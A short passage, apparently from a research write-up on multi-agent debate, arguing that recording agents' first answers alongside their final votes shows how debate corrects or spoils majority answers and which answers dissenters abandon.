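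The final votes are needed as well, because only comparing them with the first answers shows what the debate changed. On labelled questions, the comparison shows how many wrong majorities the debate corrected and how many right ones it spoiled. Without labels, it still shows how many dissenters switched sides and which answers they abandoned. Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping the full distribution of votes, not just the winning answer, and the classifier from He and colleagues uses both the separate first answers and the later changes. Saving this data takes little extra work, since the agents have already produced the answers.
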